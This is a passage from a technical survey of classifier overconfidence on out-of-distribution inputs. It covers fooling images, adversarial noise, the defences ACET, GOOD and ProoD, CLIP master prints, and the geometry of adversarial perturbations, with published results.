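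Layer normalisation largely cancels the effect of scaling the input. If it follows an affine layer, doubling an already very large input barely changes the normalised values, so the scores level off. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, conclude that confidence doesn't tend to 1 in networks with layer normalisation. Batch normalisation, which is common in image networks, doesn't prevent this because at test time it uses averages recorded during training, which don't adjust to the size of the new input.

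In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single layer normalisation in an infinitely wide network trained to convergence keeps the expected output within a limit for every possible input. Without one, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. In their experiments, small networks trained to predict numbers rather than classes behaved the same way. They also show that no single limit holds for all the sets of weights that fit the training data equally well, so the guarantee depends on the training process.

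Limited scores can still give high confidence. For example, a gap between scores that levels off at 10 gives 99.995% confidence. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) gives figures for one vision transformer whose features lie in a bounded region 110 units across. Any input whose features are at least 5.07 units from every class boundary gets at least 90% confidence, so the model could well be highly confident across most of the region. *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that moving an image away from a class boundary steadily raises confidence in convolutional networks but not in transformers. The two findings are compatible because a straight path through image space can become a curved path through feature space.

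Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization*, nevertheless describe transformers as prone to overconfidence, which they attribute to standard attention poorly preserving distances between inputs. So the theorem doesn't show that transformers must be overconfident far from their training data, but there is also no guarantee that their confidence will be low there.

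### Classifiers that lose confidence with distance

Radial basis function (RBF) networks behave in the opposite way to ReLU networks. Their scores depend on the distance from the input to each training example x_l:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l w_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

Each example contributes a bump that fades with distance, at a rate set by γ. Far from every example all the scores are close to 0, so softmax gives each of the K classes a probability close to 1/K. Hein and colleagues calculated how far is enough. Every probability is within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

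$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{A}{\ln(1+K\varepsilon)}\right)$$

where A is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, every probability is between 9% and 11% at a distance of 2.64. Making A ten times larger raises this distance only to 3.04, because the bumps fade so fast. The price is that γ has to suit the data. If it is too large, an ordinary new digit is also "far" from every training example and gets low confidence. The guarantee also does nothing for a letter that lies close to a digit.

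*Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) reports that in two-class problems, ReLU networks gave extreme probabilities on out-of-distribution data, while a Gaussian process, which bases its predictions on similarity to the training examples, stayed around 0.5, which favors neither class.

Rashid and colleagues keep the ordinary network and add an extra class for inputs to reject. The known classes' scores are weighted sums of the features, while the extra class's score is a weighted sum of their squares, with positive weights. For example, with a single feature g, a known class might score 2g and the extra class 0.01g². At g = 10, the known class scores 20 and the extra class scores 1. The scores are equal at g = 200, and at g = 1,000 the extra class leads by 10,000 to 2,000. For ReLU networks, they prove that the extra class eventually has the highest score along almost any ray, under a condition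 like the one in the original theorem.

On uniform noise multiplied by 10,000, normally trained networks had an FPR at 95% of at least 99.4% on all five datasets, and the new method had 0%. An extra class without the squares, trained on the same auxiliary images, averaged between 0% and 80% depending on the dataset. On six sets of more ordinary OOD images, the CIFAR-10 results were 51.1% for normal training, 6.0% for the extra class with the squares and 5.7% for the extra class without them. The squares therefore fix the behaviour far from the training data, while the improvement on ordinary images probably comes from the 300,000 auxiliary images used in training. Squaring doesn't help when the features are small, as they often are for plain images, because the squared term nearly vanishes. Whether the classifier rejects a black frame, for example, depends on what it learned from the auxiliary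 images.

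## What does a search find that random noise misses?

A classifier can reject every image in a noise test and still be very confident about other meaningless images, because the test picks images at random and may miss them. A search looks for them by changing an image, running the classifier on the result, and keeping the changes that raise the classifier's confidence.

Suppose a classifier of 784-pixel images is confident only when 20 particular pixels are each in the brightest tenth of their range. A uniform noise image meets this condition with probability 10⁻²⁰, so no practical noise test would find one. A search can instead start from a black image, set one randomly chosen pixel to a random value, keep the change if the confidence rises, and repeat. If each correct pixel raises the confidence a little, this takes about 28,000 tries on average. But if the confidence stays flat until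 all 20 pixels are right, the search gets no guidance and does no better than noise. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that no such image exists.

### Evolving an image from nothing

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, introduced the term "fooling images" for meaningless images that get high confidence. They had hoped that their search would produce recognisable pictures. It was an evolutionary algorithm, which needs only the classifier's outputs and no access to its weights. The algorithm keeps an archive with one image per class, the one that has scored highest for that class so far, and repeats four steps:

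1. Pick an image from the archive at random.
2. Change it at random.
3. Run the classifier on the changed image.
4. Wherever the changed image gets a higher probability for a class than the stored image, store it there instead.

The effect of a random change to an image depends on the encoding, which is how the program represents the image. A direct encoding stores one number for each pixel's brightness, or three for its colour. The images start as uniform noise. Each change alters about 10% of the numbers at first, and this share halves every 1,000 generations. The resulting images still look like static.

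The other encoding stores a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network, that takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. Its units compute simple functions such as sines and bell curves. A sine of the vertical coordinate makes horizontal stripes, and a bell curve of the horizontal coordinate makes the left half mirror the right. One change to the network can alter the whole picture. On Picbreeder, a website where people choose which images to breed from, users have evolved pictures with this encoding that both people and an ImageNet classifier recognise.

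On MNIST, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations, against a network that misclassified fewer than 1% of real digits. ImageNet was harder. Against AlexNet, an early convolutional network, the direct encoding reached a median of 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although it reached 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. The pattern encoding reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on correctly classified photographs was 86.7%, so a threshold high enough to reject half of the patterns would also reject more than half of those photographs.

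Many of the patterns contain some feature of their class. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" is a repeating grid of buttons. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated elements, the network's confidence often dropped slightly, which suggests that the network responds to local details more than to an object's overall shape. The network only has to tell the classes apart, and red stitching may be enough for that.

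The search did worst on cats and dogs, which have many classes in ImageNet. One explanation is that the network was trained on more images of these animals and is harder to fool about them. Another is that a dog-like pattern resembles several breeds at once, so softmax divides the probability among them. In that case, confidence in any one breed is low, but the network may still assign a high total probability to dogs.

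A tester who has the network's weights can search faster with gradient ascent. The gradient of a class's probability p_k gives the direction in pixel space in which that probability rises fastest, and the search takes repeated small steps of size η in that direction:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x\, p_k(x)$$

A search that started from the average ImageNet image with a little noise added produced mostly unrecognisable images, which the classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence. Blurring the image after every step made the results easier to recognise, but with stronger blurring, the classifier's confidence never reached 99% for many classes.

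### The search space and the budget

Both ImageNet searches had the same objective and the same network, so the gap between 21.59% and 88.11% reflects which images each search could easily reach. The search space can matter as much as the objective. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) give another example using CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. When they adjusted the pixels directly to match a caption, they got noise-like patterns. They then tried building the image as a sum of layers with resolutions from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224. They adjusted all the layers together, shifting the image slightly and adding noise at each step. A change to the coarsest layer recolours the whole picture, while a change to the finest can affect a single pixel. This search used the same kind of objective but produced recognisable pictures, including some of volcanic eruptions.

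If a search produces a recognisable image of a volcano and the model scores it highly for "volcano", the model has not made a mistake. The search space therefore also affects whether the search produces a fooling input.

Search results also depend on the query budget, where a query is one run of the classifier on one image. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated both evolutionary searches on AlexNet and two later networks, ResNet-50 (convolutional) and ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer). It first used the original budgets, about 2,000 queries per class for patterns and 8,000 for pixels, and then gave both searches 50,000. The table shows the median confidence over all classes.

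| Network | Encoding | Original budget | 50,000 queries per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Patterns | 90.8% | 99.2% |
| AlexNet | Pixels | 25.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Patterns | 51.6% | 81.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Pixels | 28.7% | 79.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | Patterns | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | Pixels | 95.1% | 99.5% |

The direct pixel search therefore did poorly on AlexNet largely because it had too few queries. Searching with patterns took far fewer queries on the two convolutional networks, but this advantage nearly vanished once both searches had plenty. Patterns also take longer to compute: the longer AlexNet run took 74 hours with patterns and 2 hours with pixels. The original pixel search alone might have led someone to conclude that AlexNet was fairly safe from static.

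### Fooling several networks at once

Some fooling images work on more than one network. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images against one network and tested them on a second with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. On ImageNet, 64.4% of the images got the same label from both networks, but only 6.1% got at least 99% confidence from both. On MNIST, the figures were 46.0% and 27.3%.

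Agreement was lower between networks of different designs. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet gave the same label as AlexNet to 17.3% of those evolved against AlexNet. With 1,000 classes, agreement by chance would be around 0.1%, so the networks must have learned some of the same features. Testing a new network on a stored collection of fooling images takes about as little compute as testing it on noise. However, the result will understate the problem, because a fresh search can also exploit weaknesses specific to the new network.

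An ensemble defence did not stop the search from finding images that fooled every member. The search targeted the average confidence of three networks with different designs. After 4,000 generations, it had found images with an average of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes, and the median over all classes was 65.2%. For three confidences to average 90%, each must be at least 70%, so each of those 231 images fooled all three networks.

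### The same noise with and without a search

Comparing evolved patterns with a noise test changes two things at once, because the images differ in kind as well as in how the tester chose them. Hein and colleagues made a closer comparison. They generated noise images and then searched for the most confident image near each one. If z is a noise image, its adversarial noise image is

$$u^* = \underset{\lVert u - z\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}{\arg\max}\;\; \max_k\; p_k(u)$$

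The expression under "arg max" lets each pixel value change by at most ε, which was 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1. The search used projected gradient descent (PGD), here taking small steps up the gradient rather than down. After each step, PGD moves any value that has passed the limit back to it. The starting images were smoothed noise, half made from uniform noise and half from training images with shuffled pixels.

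The next table gives the FPR at 95% with confidence as the score. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers. CEDA and ACET are training methods that use noise.

| Training data | Normal: noise | Normal: adversarial noise | CEDA: noise | CEDA: adversarial noise | ACET: noise | ACET: adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| SVHN | 32.5% | 100% | 0.0% | 94.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
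| CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 100% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 92.8% | 100% | 0.0% | 98.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The search was most informative where random noise had revealed no failures. With the normally trained MNIST network, the detector rejected every noise image, but the search found an image near each one that the detector accepted. Average confidence rose from 46.3% on the noise images to 100.0% on the images the search found. On CIFAR-10, the network had already accepted 81.8% of the plain noise, so the tester would have known about the problem without a search.

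A change of 0.3 is large enough to see, so the search could in principle have added a visible digit to the noise. Hein and colleagues saw nothing resembling a digit in their examples, but anyone using a different search would have to check its examples too.

### Training on the images that fooled the network

Nguyen and colleagues tried to defend MNIST networks against fooling images by adding the images to the training data as a separate class. They then searched for images that fooled the retrained network, added those too, and repeated this until they had trained 15 networks. The median confidence in the new fooling images dipped to 72.5% for the fourth network and 76.1% for the seventh, but it was back at 99.15% for the fifteenth, by which time fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set.

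On ImageNet, one round of retraining with 9,000 fooling images cut the network's median confidence in newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%, with no loss of accuracy on the original classes. A likely reason is that evolved patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. When the retrained network received 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder, it put 45 of them in the fooling class, so it had learned to detect the style of pattern-encoded images, whether or not they showed a recognisable object. The second search also used pattern-encoded images, so the drop in confidence is not evidence that the network would withstand a search with a different encoding.

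Gupta and colleagues had less success when they retrained only the last layer of each network. The median for the pixel search on ResNet-50 fell from 79.5% to 2.6%, but in the other five combinations of network and evolutionary search, the median stayed at 60% or higher. With patterns on AlexNet, for example, it fell only from 90.8% to 84.0%. Retraining the last layer can only reweight features that the network already computes, which may explain why the effect was so much smaller than when Nguyen and colleagues trained the whole network.

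CEDA (confidence-enhancing data augmentation) needs no search. Half of each training batch consists of noise images, and on these the training lowers the largest log-probability. With real images x_i and their labels y_i, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\max_k \log p_k(z)\right]$$

The first term is the usual penalty for low probability on the correct class. The second is smallest when every class gets the same probability on noise, and λ sets its weight. ACET (adversarial confidence-enhanced training) replaces the second term with the worst case near each noise image:

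$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\max_{\lVert u - z\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \max_k \log p_k(u)\right]$$

In practice, ACET runs a 40-step search from each noise image during training and trains on the result. The final test used 200 steps.

On CIFAR-10, the networks trained with CEDA and ACET both rejected all plain noise, so a test with plain noise could not have distinguished them. On adversarial noise, the CEDA network accepted 98.3% of inputs and the ACET network accepted 0.8%. Neither method increased the classification error, which was 8.87% with normal training and with CEDA, and 8.44% with ACET.

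MNIST is an exception. CEDA also held up against adversarial noise there, and did slightly better than ACET. Perhaps smoothed noise is so unlike digits that low confidence on the noise extends to everything near it. The search may also have got stuck, because training that pushes confidence down can make the network completely flat around noise, which leaves no gradient to follow. But Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) later ran a stronger search in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, and it also failed against uniform noise on an MNIST network they had trained with CEDA on natural images. This makes it more likely that the robustness was real.

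A network that is robust near noise doesn't necessarily reject photographs well. The CIFAR-10 network trained with ACET accepted 71.1% of CIFAR-100 photographs, while the normally trained network accepted 71.5%. ACET did lower the acceptance rate for house numbers, from 78.3% to 11.8%.

The 0.8% for ACET also depends on how good the search was. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, attacked CIFAR-10 networks they had trained with ACET on natural images. They combined several search methods, including one that needs no gradients, and started from several points to escape flat regions. Changes of at most 0.01 per pixel value cut the AUROC on house numbers from 99.3% to 4.6%. These networks differ from the original in their training images and the size of the changes they trained on, so the 0.8% may still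 be right for the original network. But a search can only show that failures exist, and a better one may find more.

### Guaranteed limits on confidence

Instead of running a stronger search, one can prove that no image within the limit gets high confidence. Bitterwolf and colleagues do this with interval bound propagation, which tracks a range for every number in the network rather than a single value. Each pixel value x starts as the range from x − ε to x + ε.

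Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b + 1, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The largest possible result combines the largest a with the smallest b, which gives 1.9, and the smallest is 0.9. The calculation passes these limits on to the next layer, and so on to the end, where it yields a limit D_kl on how far the score of class k can exceed that of class l. For every image u in the allowed region, the confidence then satisfies

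$$\max_k p_k(u) \;\le\; \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_{l} e^{-D_{kl}}}$$

with D_kk = 0. If there are ten classes and no score can exceed another by more than 1, the confidence can't be above 1/(1 + 9e⁻¹), or about 23%.

The limits are safe but often too wide, because the method does not track how the numbers depend on each other. If two units both output a, which lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the method only establishes that it lies between −1 and 1. The excess grows with each layer, and in a normally trained deep network the limits become too wide to be useful. The network therefore has to be shallow and trained to lower the limits directly. The resulting method, GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), lowers them on a large set of natural images from outside the classifier's task.

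One example uses a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. A network trained with outlier exposure, which trains for low confidence on unrelated photographs, had low confidence on the original but became overconfident after a search changed the pixel values by at most 0.01. The GOOD network's confidence provably stays at or below 22.7% for any change within that limit.

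GOOD provides this guarantee while matching the 90.1% accuracy of a normally trained network of similar design on CIFAR-10, but deeper networks reach 95%. Training for the guarantee can also make a network worse at rejecting unaltered photographs. When GOOD enforced the limits on all its outlier images, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 photographs was 70.0%, compared with 84.3% for normal training. Some of the outlier images belonged to CIFAR-10 classes, and the network could keep its confidence low on those only by lowering it on ordinary images too. Enforcing the limits on only the easiest 80% of the outlier images raised the AUROC to 85.6%, but reduced the guaranteed AUROC from 54.2% to 42.3%.

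Meinke and colleagues avoid the loss of accuracy by leaving the classifier as it is and adding a small second network, for which they can prove limits. This network estimates the probability q(x) that an image belongs to the classifier's task at all. The combined method, called ProoD, outputs

$$p_k(x) = q(x)\, c_k(x) + \frac{1 - q(x)}{K}$$

where c_k(x) is the ordinary classifier's probability for class k. When q is small, every class gets close to 1/K whatever the classifier returns. If there are ten classes and interval bounds show that q stays below 0.2 throughout the allowed region, the confidence can't exceed 0.2 + 0.8/10, or 28%. A constraint on the second network's last layer also removes the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from the data.

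The following results are for CIFAR-10 classifiers and smoothed noise, with changes of up to 0.01 per pixel value. GOOD enforces its limits on the easiest 80% of the outlier images. The last column gives the AUROC that each method guarantees against any search.

| Training method | Accuracy | AUROC on noise | AUROC after search | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.0% | 98.0% | 0.7% | 0% |
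| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 99.9% | 1.5% | 0% |
| ACET | 93.4% | 99.9% | 40.2% | 0% |
| GOOD | 87.4% | 96.2% | 89.9% | 72.9% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 99.9% | 38.8% | 38.2% |

The five methods perform similarly on unaltered noise, and GOOD, the most robust of them, comes last. Their results differ widely under the search. For ProoD, the search result and the guarantee are only 0.6 points apart, so the true worst case is known almost exactly and a better search would find little more. For ACET, the worst case could be anywhere between 0% and 40.2%.

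A guaranteed AUROC of 38.2% is still weak, since guessing gives 50%. Meinke and colleagues also report that no current method, including theirs, could guarantee a useful limit on the FPR at 95%, which is closer to what a detector's operator needs to know.

Later work made such proofs more widely applicable. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) adds a denoising model and obtains guaranteed limits for standard OOD detectors. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) concludes that methods with guarantees can't compete with adversarial training for changes of up to 8/255 (about 0.03) per pixel value. Adversarial training uses the results of a search as training data, as ACET does, and offers no guarantee.

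### Can newer models still be fooled?

Gupta and colleagues also devised a much simpler search, called SPOOF. It starts from a black image, repeatedly sets one colour value of a random pixel to a random number, and keeps each change that raises the confidence in the chosen class. After 50,000 queries per class, the median confidence was 96.9% on AlexNet, 98.0% on ResNet-50 and 99.6% on ViT-B/16, and the search had changed only 1% to 4% of the pixels. To a person, the resulting images look like scattered coloured dots on a black background.

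Mean confidence was 99.4% on the transformer but only 75.4% on AlexNet, where a minority of classes resisted in a way the medians don't show. After the networks were retrained with fooling images as an extra class, SPOOF still reached medians above 97% on all three, although it needed three times as many queries. The transformer was the easiest of the three to fool with both SPOOF and the direct pixel search, so its newer design gave no protection here. Gupta and colleagues call ViT-B/16 "arguably the current state-of-the-art classifier", which overstates the standing of a design from 2020. They measured only the classifiers' own confidence, and a separate OOD detector might have rejected many of these images.

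The search took only 12 minutes to 1 hour 40 minutes for all 1,000 classes on NVIDIA H200 graphics processors. But it used 50 million queries, compared with 6,800 images in the full set of noise tests described earlier, so a company that sells access to its classifier by the query would probably notice the search.

A search can also find a single image that CLIP matches to many captions at once. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, searched for such an image by raising its lowest similarity to any of the captions. CLIP gave each of ten famous paintings a similarity of about 0.3 to its own title. A random noise image scored below 0.2 on every title, while the image found by the search scored about 0.54 on all ten. Another such image, which targeted 25 ImageNet classes, scored higher than 99.92% of the real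 photographs of those classes. An image found without access to CLIP's weights scored higher than 97.92% of them.

Such images are possible because CLIP never aligns real pictures closely with their captions. A real picture that perfectly matches its caption scores 0.3 out of a possible 1, which leaves plenty of room for images that are not real pictures to score higher. The main danger is to image search, where one planted file could rank first for many queries. Softmax helps, as it did in the noise tests, because an image that matches 25 captions equally well gets at most 4% for each.

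Shifting CLIP's representations of images and text closer together cut the existing image's success rate from 99.92% to 3.2%. But when Freiberger and colleagues ran a new search against the shifted model, the new image beat 63.2% of the real photographs. A tester who reused the old image would have greatly overrated the defence. Two newer models of the same type, BLIP and SigLIP, were also vulnerable.

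For models that answer questions about images in free text, the 2026 evidence comes from a simple test rather than a search. *To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) replaced the images in existing question sets with blank ones and recorded whether nine open-weight models still answered. The models declined in 47.8% of cases overall. Pixtral-12B answered in 72%, while the Qwen3-VL models declined in 93% to 98%. The older Qwen2.5-VL models more often made up an answer even though their internal signals registered the blank image, and the largest version did so more than the smallest (40.1% against 25.5%). The newest generation has therefore mostly learned to handle a blank image, but SPOOF used its black canvas only as a starting point. A search that alters a few pixels of the blank image at a time would show whether Qwen3-VL still declines to answer.

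## What do small adversarial perturbations reveal?

Researchers can also start from an image that the classifier labels correctly and search for the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel it. The original label is still correct, so a new label is an error, and it shows that the boundary between two classes passes close to a real image.

### How a search finds the perturbation

The search tries to raise the loss, a number that is large when the classifier gives the true class a low probability. For an image x whose true class is y, the usual loss is

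$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) = -\log p_y(x)$$

It is 0.11 when the true class gets a probability of 90%, and 2.30 when it gets 10%. Training lowers the loss by changing the network's weights. An attack leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by changing the image. Stutz and colleagues write the problem as

$$\max_\delta\; \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon, \quad 0 \le x+\delta \le 1$$

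Here δ is the perturbation, and the first condition allows no pixel value to change by more than ε. Projected gradient descent, the method that found adversarial noise in the last section, solves this approximately by repeating one step:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\big(\delta + \eta\, \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\, y)\big)$$

As before, η is the step size, and the projection Π moves any value beyond a limit back to that limit. A common limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031. A pixel value that starts at 0.500 can then end anywhere between 0.469 and 0.531, so if a step takes it to 0.540, the projection returns it to 0.531. Some tests instead limit the length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

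Stutz and colleagues ran 40 steps from each of five random starting points near the image and stopped as soon as the label changed.

Testers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the limit. They can't try every perturbation, so they count the correctly labeled images on which their attacks fail. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

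This kind of test measures the distance from real images to the decision boundary and doesn't test rejection. A classifier could keep the right label on every perturbed digit and still label static as a 5 with 99% confidence. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show the opposite failure in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*. They reverse the search to make images that differ greatly from the original but keep its label, and conclude that such images are spread widely through the input space. A search with a small limit on δ can't reach them.

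A perturbation can also show which feature a classifier relies on. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes images that contain one vertical or one horizontal line. Every pixel is also slightly brighter in the vertical images and slightly darker in the horizontal ones, by the same amount a. A linear classifier can label all of these images correctly by adding up the pixels, without using the direction of the line. In a 5 by 5 vertical image with a = 0.02, darkening every pixel by just over 0.02 reverses the classifier's answer, although the line hasn't moved. Ordinary test images would never expose this, because brightness and direction always agree in them.

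### Why random noise has to be so much larger

Consider a linear classifier with two classes, and let g(x) = w · x + b be the score of the correct class minus the score of the other. The decision boundary is the flat surface where g is 0, and w is perpendicular to it. A perturbation δ changes g by w · δ, so only the part of δ that points along w makes any difference. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary therefore points straight against w and has length

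$$r = \frac{g(x)}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

In high dimensions, a random direction usually has only a small component along w. The squared components of a vector of length 1 in d dimensions add up to 1, and a random vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so its squared component along w averages 1/d. The component itself is typically about 1/√d in size. A random perturbation must therefore be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial one to reach the boundary, and half of all random directions lead away from the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues proved in 2015 that for linear classifiers, robustness to random noise exceeds robustness to adversarial perturbations by a factor proportional to √d.

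With Gaussian noise, the chance of a changed label has a simple formula. Noise with a standard deviation of σ per pixel value has a length close to σ√d, which grows with the number of dimensions. Its component along w has a standard deviation of σ however many dimensions there are. The probability of crossing the boundary is therefore

$$P(\text{label changes}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

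where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

Suppose a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, lies 0.5 from the boundary, and each value receives random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise has a length of about 0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 38.8, or 78 times the distance to the boundary, and makes the picture visibly grainy. But it changes the label only if its component along w is at least five standard deviations towards the boundary, which happens with probability Φ(−5), or about 3 in 10 million. A step just over 0.5 long, taken along w towards the boundary, always changes the label. Spread evenly over all the pixel values, that step alters each by about 0.0013, a third of one brightness level out of 256, which nobody could see.

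Stronger noise does better, though slowly at first. At a standard deviation of 0.2 the chance of a changed label is 0.6%. At 0.5 it is 16%, and the noise is then 194 long, or √d times the distance to the boundary. (These figures ignore clipping, which would matter a good deal for noise this strong.)

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied cases between random noise and a full search. They choose a random subspace with m dimensions and look for the shortest perturbation within it that changes the label. For a linear classifier, its length is about √(d/m) times r. With only 1% of the dimensions, the perturbation is about ten times as long as the shortest one in the full space. In the example above, its length would be 5, compared with 194 for a single random direction. An attacker who controls only a small random part of the image space therefore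 has most of the advantage of a full search.

The same paper extends the result to curved boundaries, provided they don't curve too sharply. It measures curvature by the radius of the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. The theorem requires this radius to be at least 5rd/m everywhere. In the example, a single random direction (m = 1) would require a radius of at least 376,000, although opposite corners of the image space are only 388 apart. So for fully random noise, the condition nearly requires a flat boundary. With 1% of the dimensions, a radius somewhat above 250 is enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, however. For real networks, the better evidence is Fawzi and colleagues' finding that their estimates closely matched measurements on several deep networks.

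### What errors in noise predict

The same formula works in reverse. If a classifier is linear, the share μ of noisy copies of an image that it gets wrong determines how far away the nearest error is:

$$r = -\sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a 1% error rate in noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which puts the nearest error 0.23 from the original image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. With only three dimensions, the noisy copy would be 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error. The gap between the two distances therefore comes from the number of dimensions.

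Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked whether the prediction holds for them. For each test image, they measured the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and they used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. On several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the distance to the error they found was close to the linear prediction for most images. They conclude that nearby errors are unsurprising, given how often networks misclassify noisy images. An adversarially trained network departed furthest from the prediction, with errors further away than predicted.

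The prediction can fail badly for a single image, because an estimate based on one kind of error can miss a much closer error of another kind. At a noise level of 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle", which gives a predicted distance of 0.246 to the nearest such error. A search aimed at one class found an error at 0.189, reasonably close to the prediction. But when the search could choose any class, it found an error at 0.024, which the network labelled "indri", a kind of lemur.

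The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to every classifier, whatever the shape of its boundary. If a share μ of an image's noisy copies are errors and the noise has standard deviation σ, at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. With a 1% error rate and a standard deviation of 0.1, that distance is 0.23. The median distance from a noisy copy to an error is largest when the boundary is flat. The inequality does not bound the distance from the clean image to an error, and the evidence for that distance still comes from measurements.

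Testing in Gaussian noise is therefore a quick way to check a claimed defence. Several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, had seemed to work because they left the search for adversarial perturbations without a useful gradient, although the errors were still there. Ford and colleagues found that none of the failed defences they examined improved accuracy in noise. A lack of improvement suggests that a defence has failed but doesn't prove it, because an adversarially trained MNIST network, whose decision boundary was not close to flat, resisted small perturbations without doing any better in noise. Resisting small perturbations also doesn't protect against every kind of image damage. On CIFAR-10 images with the most severe loss of contrast, a normally trained network was right 85% of the time and an adversarially trained one 55%.

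### Do perturbations leave the data manifold?

The meaning of a wrong label on a perturbed image depends on whether the image is on the manifold. An on-manifold image could turn up in ordinary use, while an off-manifold image would almost never occur unless someone made it.

Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial perturbations leave the manifold almost at right angles, both for letters that a program drew from fonts and for handwriting. Each of the program's images depended only on its letter, its font and a few settings for position, size, slant and rotation, so the researchers could adjust these settings to find the closest match to any perturbed image. For handwriting, they approximated the manifold with the flat surface through an image's 50 nearest neighbours. The result is intuitive for handwriting because the background pixels are always black, so a perturbation that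 brightens them makes an image no scanner would have produced.

To find errors on the manifold, the search changes the settings rather than the pixels:

$$\max_\zeta\; \mathcal{L}\big(\mathrm{dec}(z + \zeta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\zeta\rVert_\infty \le \eta$$

Here z is the settings of the original image, ζ is the change to them, η now limits that change, and "dec" is the program that draws the image. For real data, a generative model replaces the program. Stutz and colleagues trained a separate model for each class, so that an altered 5 would still be a 5. They found on-manifold errors in every dataset they tried, but these were harder to find than ordinary perturbations and usually changed the pixels more.

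They then trained networks on 250 to 40,000 images. With more training data, the networks made fewer mistakes on ordinary test images and the on-manifold search succeeded less often, but the ordinary search succeeded about as often as before. On-manifold errors therefore seem to be the same mistakes that a test on ordinary data measures, though the search finds them more efficiently. More data reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them, because classes can overlap and, as Malinin and Gales note, no classifier can do better than that overlap allows.

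Off-manifold errors need a different remedy, such as adversarial training. On the fonts, adversarial training needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data as normal training to reach the same accuracy, because the network has to learn about noise patterns as well as letters. Training on the on-manifold errors made networks more accurate, but the gain was smaller where the generative model fit the data less well. On photographs of faces, many of the supposedly on-manifold examples did not look realistic.

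These results don't conflict with those of Ford and colleagues, who found that boundaries are further away when there are fewer errors in noise. Stutz and colleagues counted errors on clean images, and a network can improve on those without improving on noisy images, which are off the manifold.

### The concentric spheres

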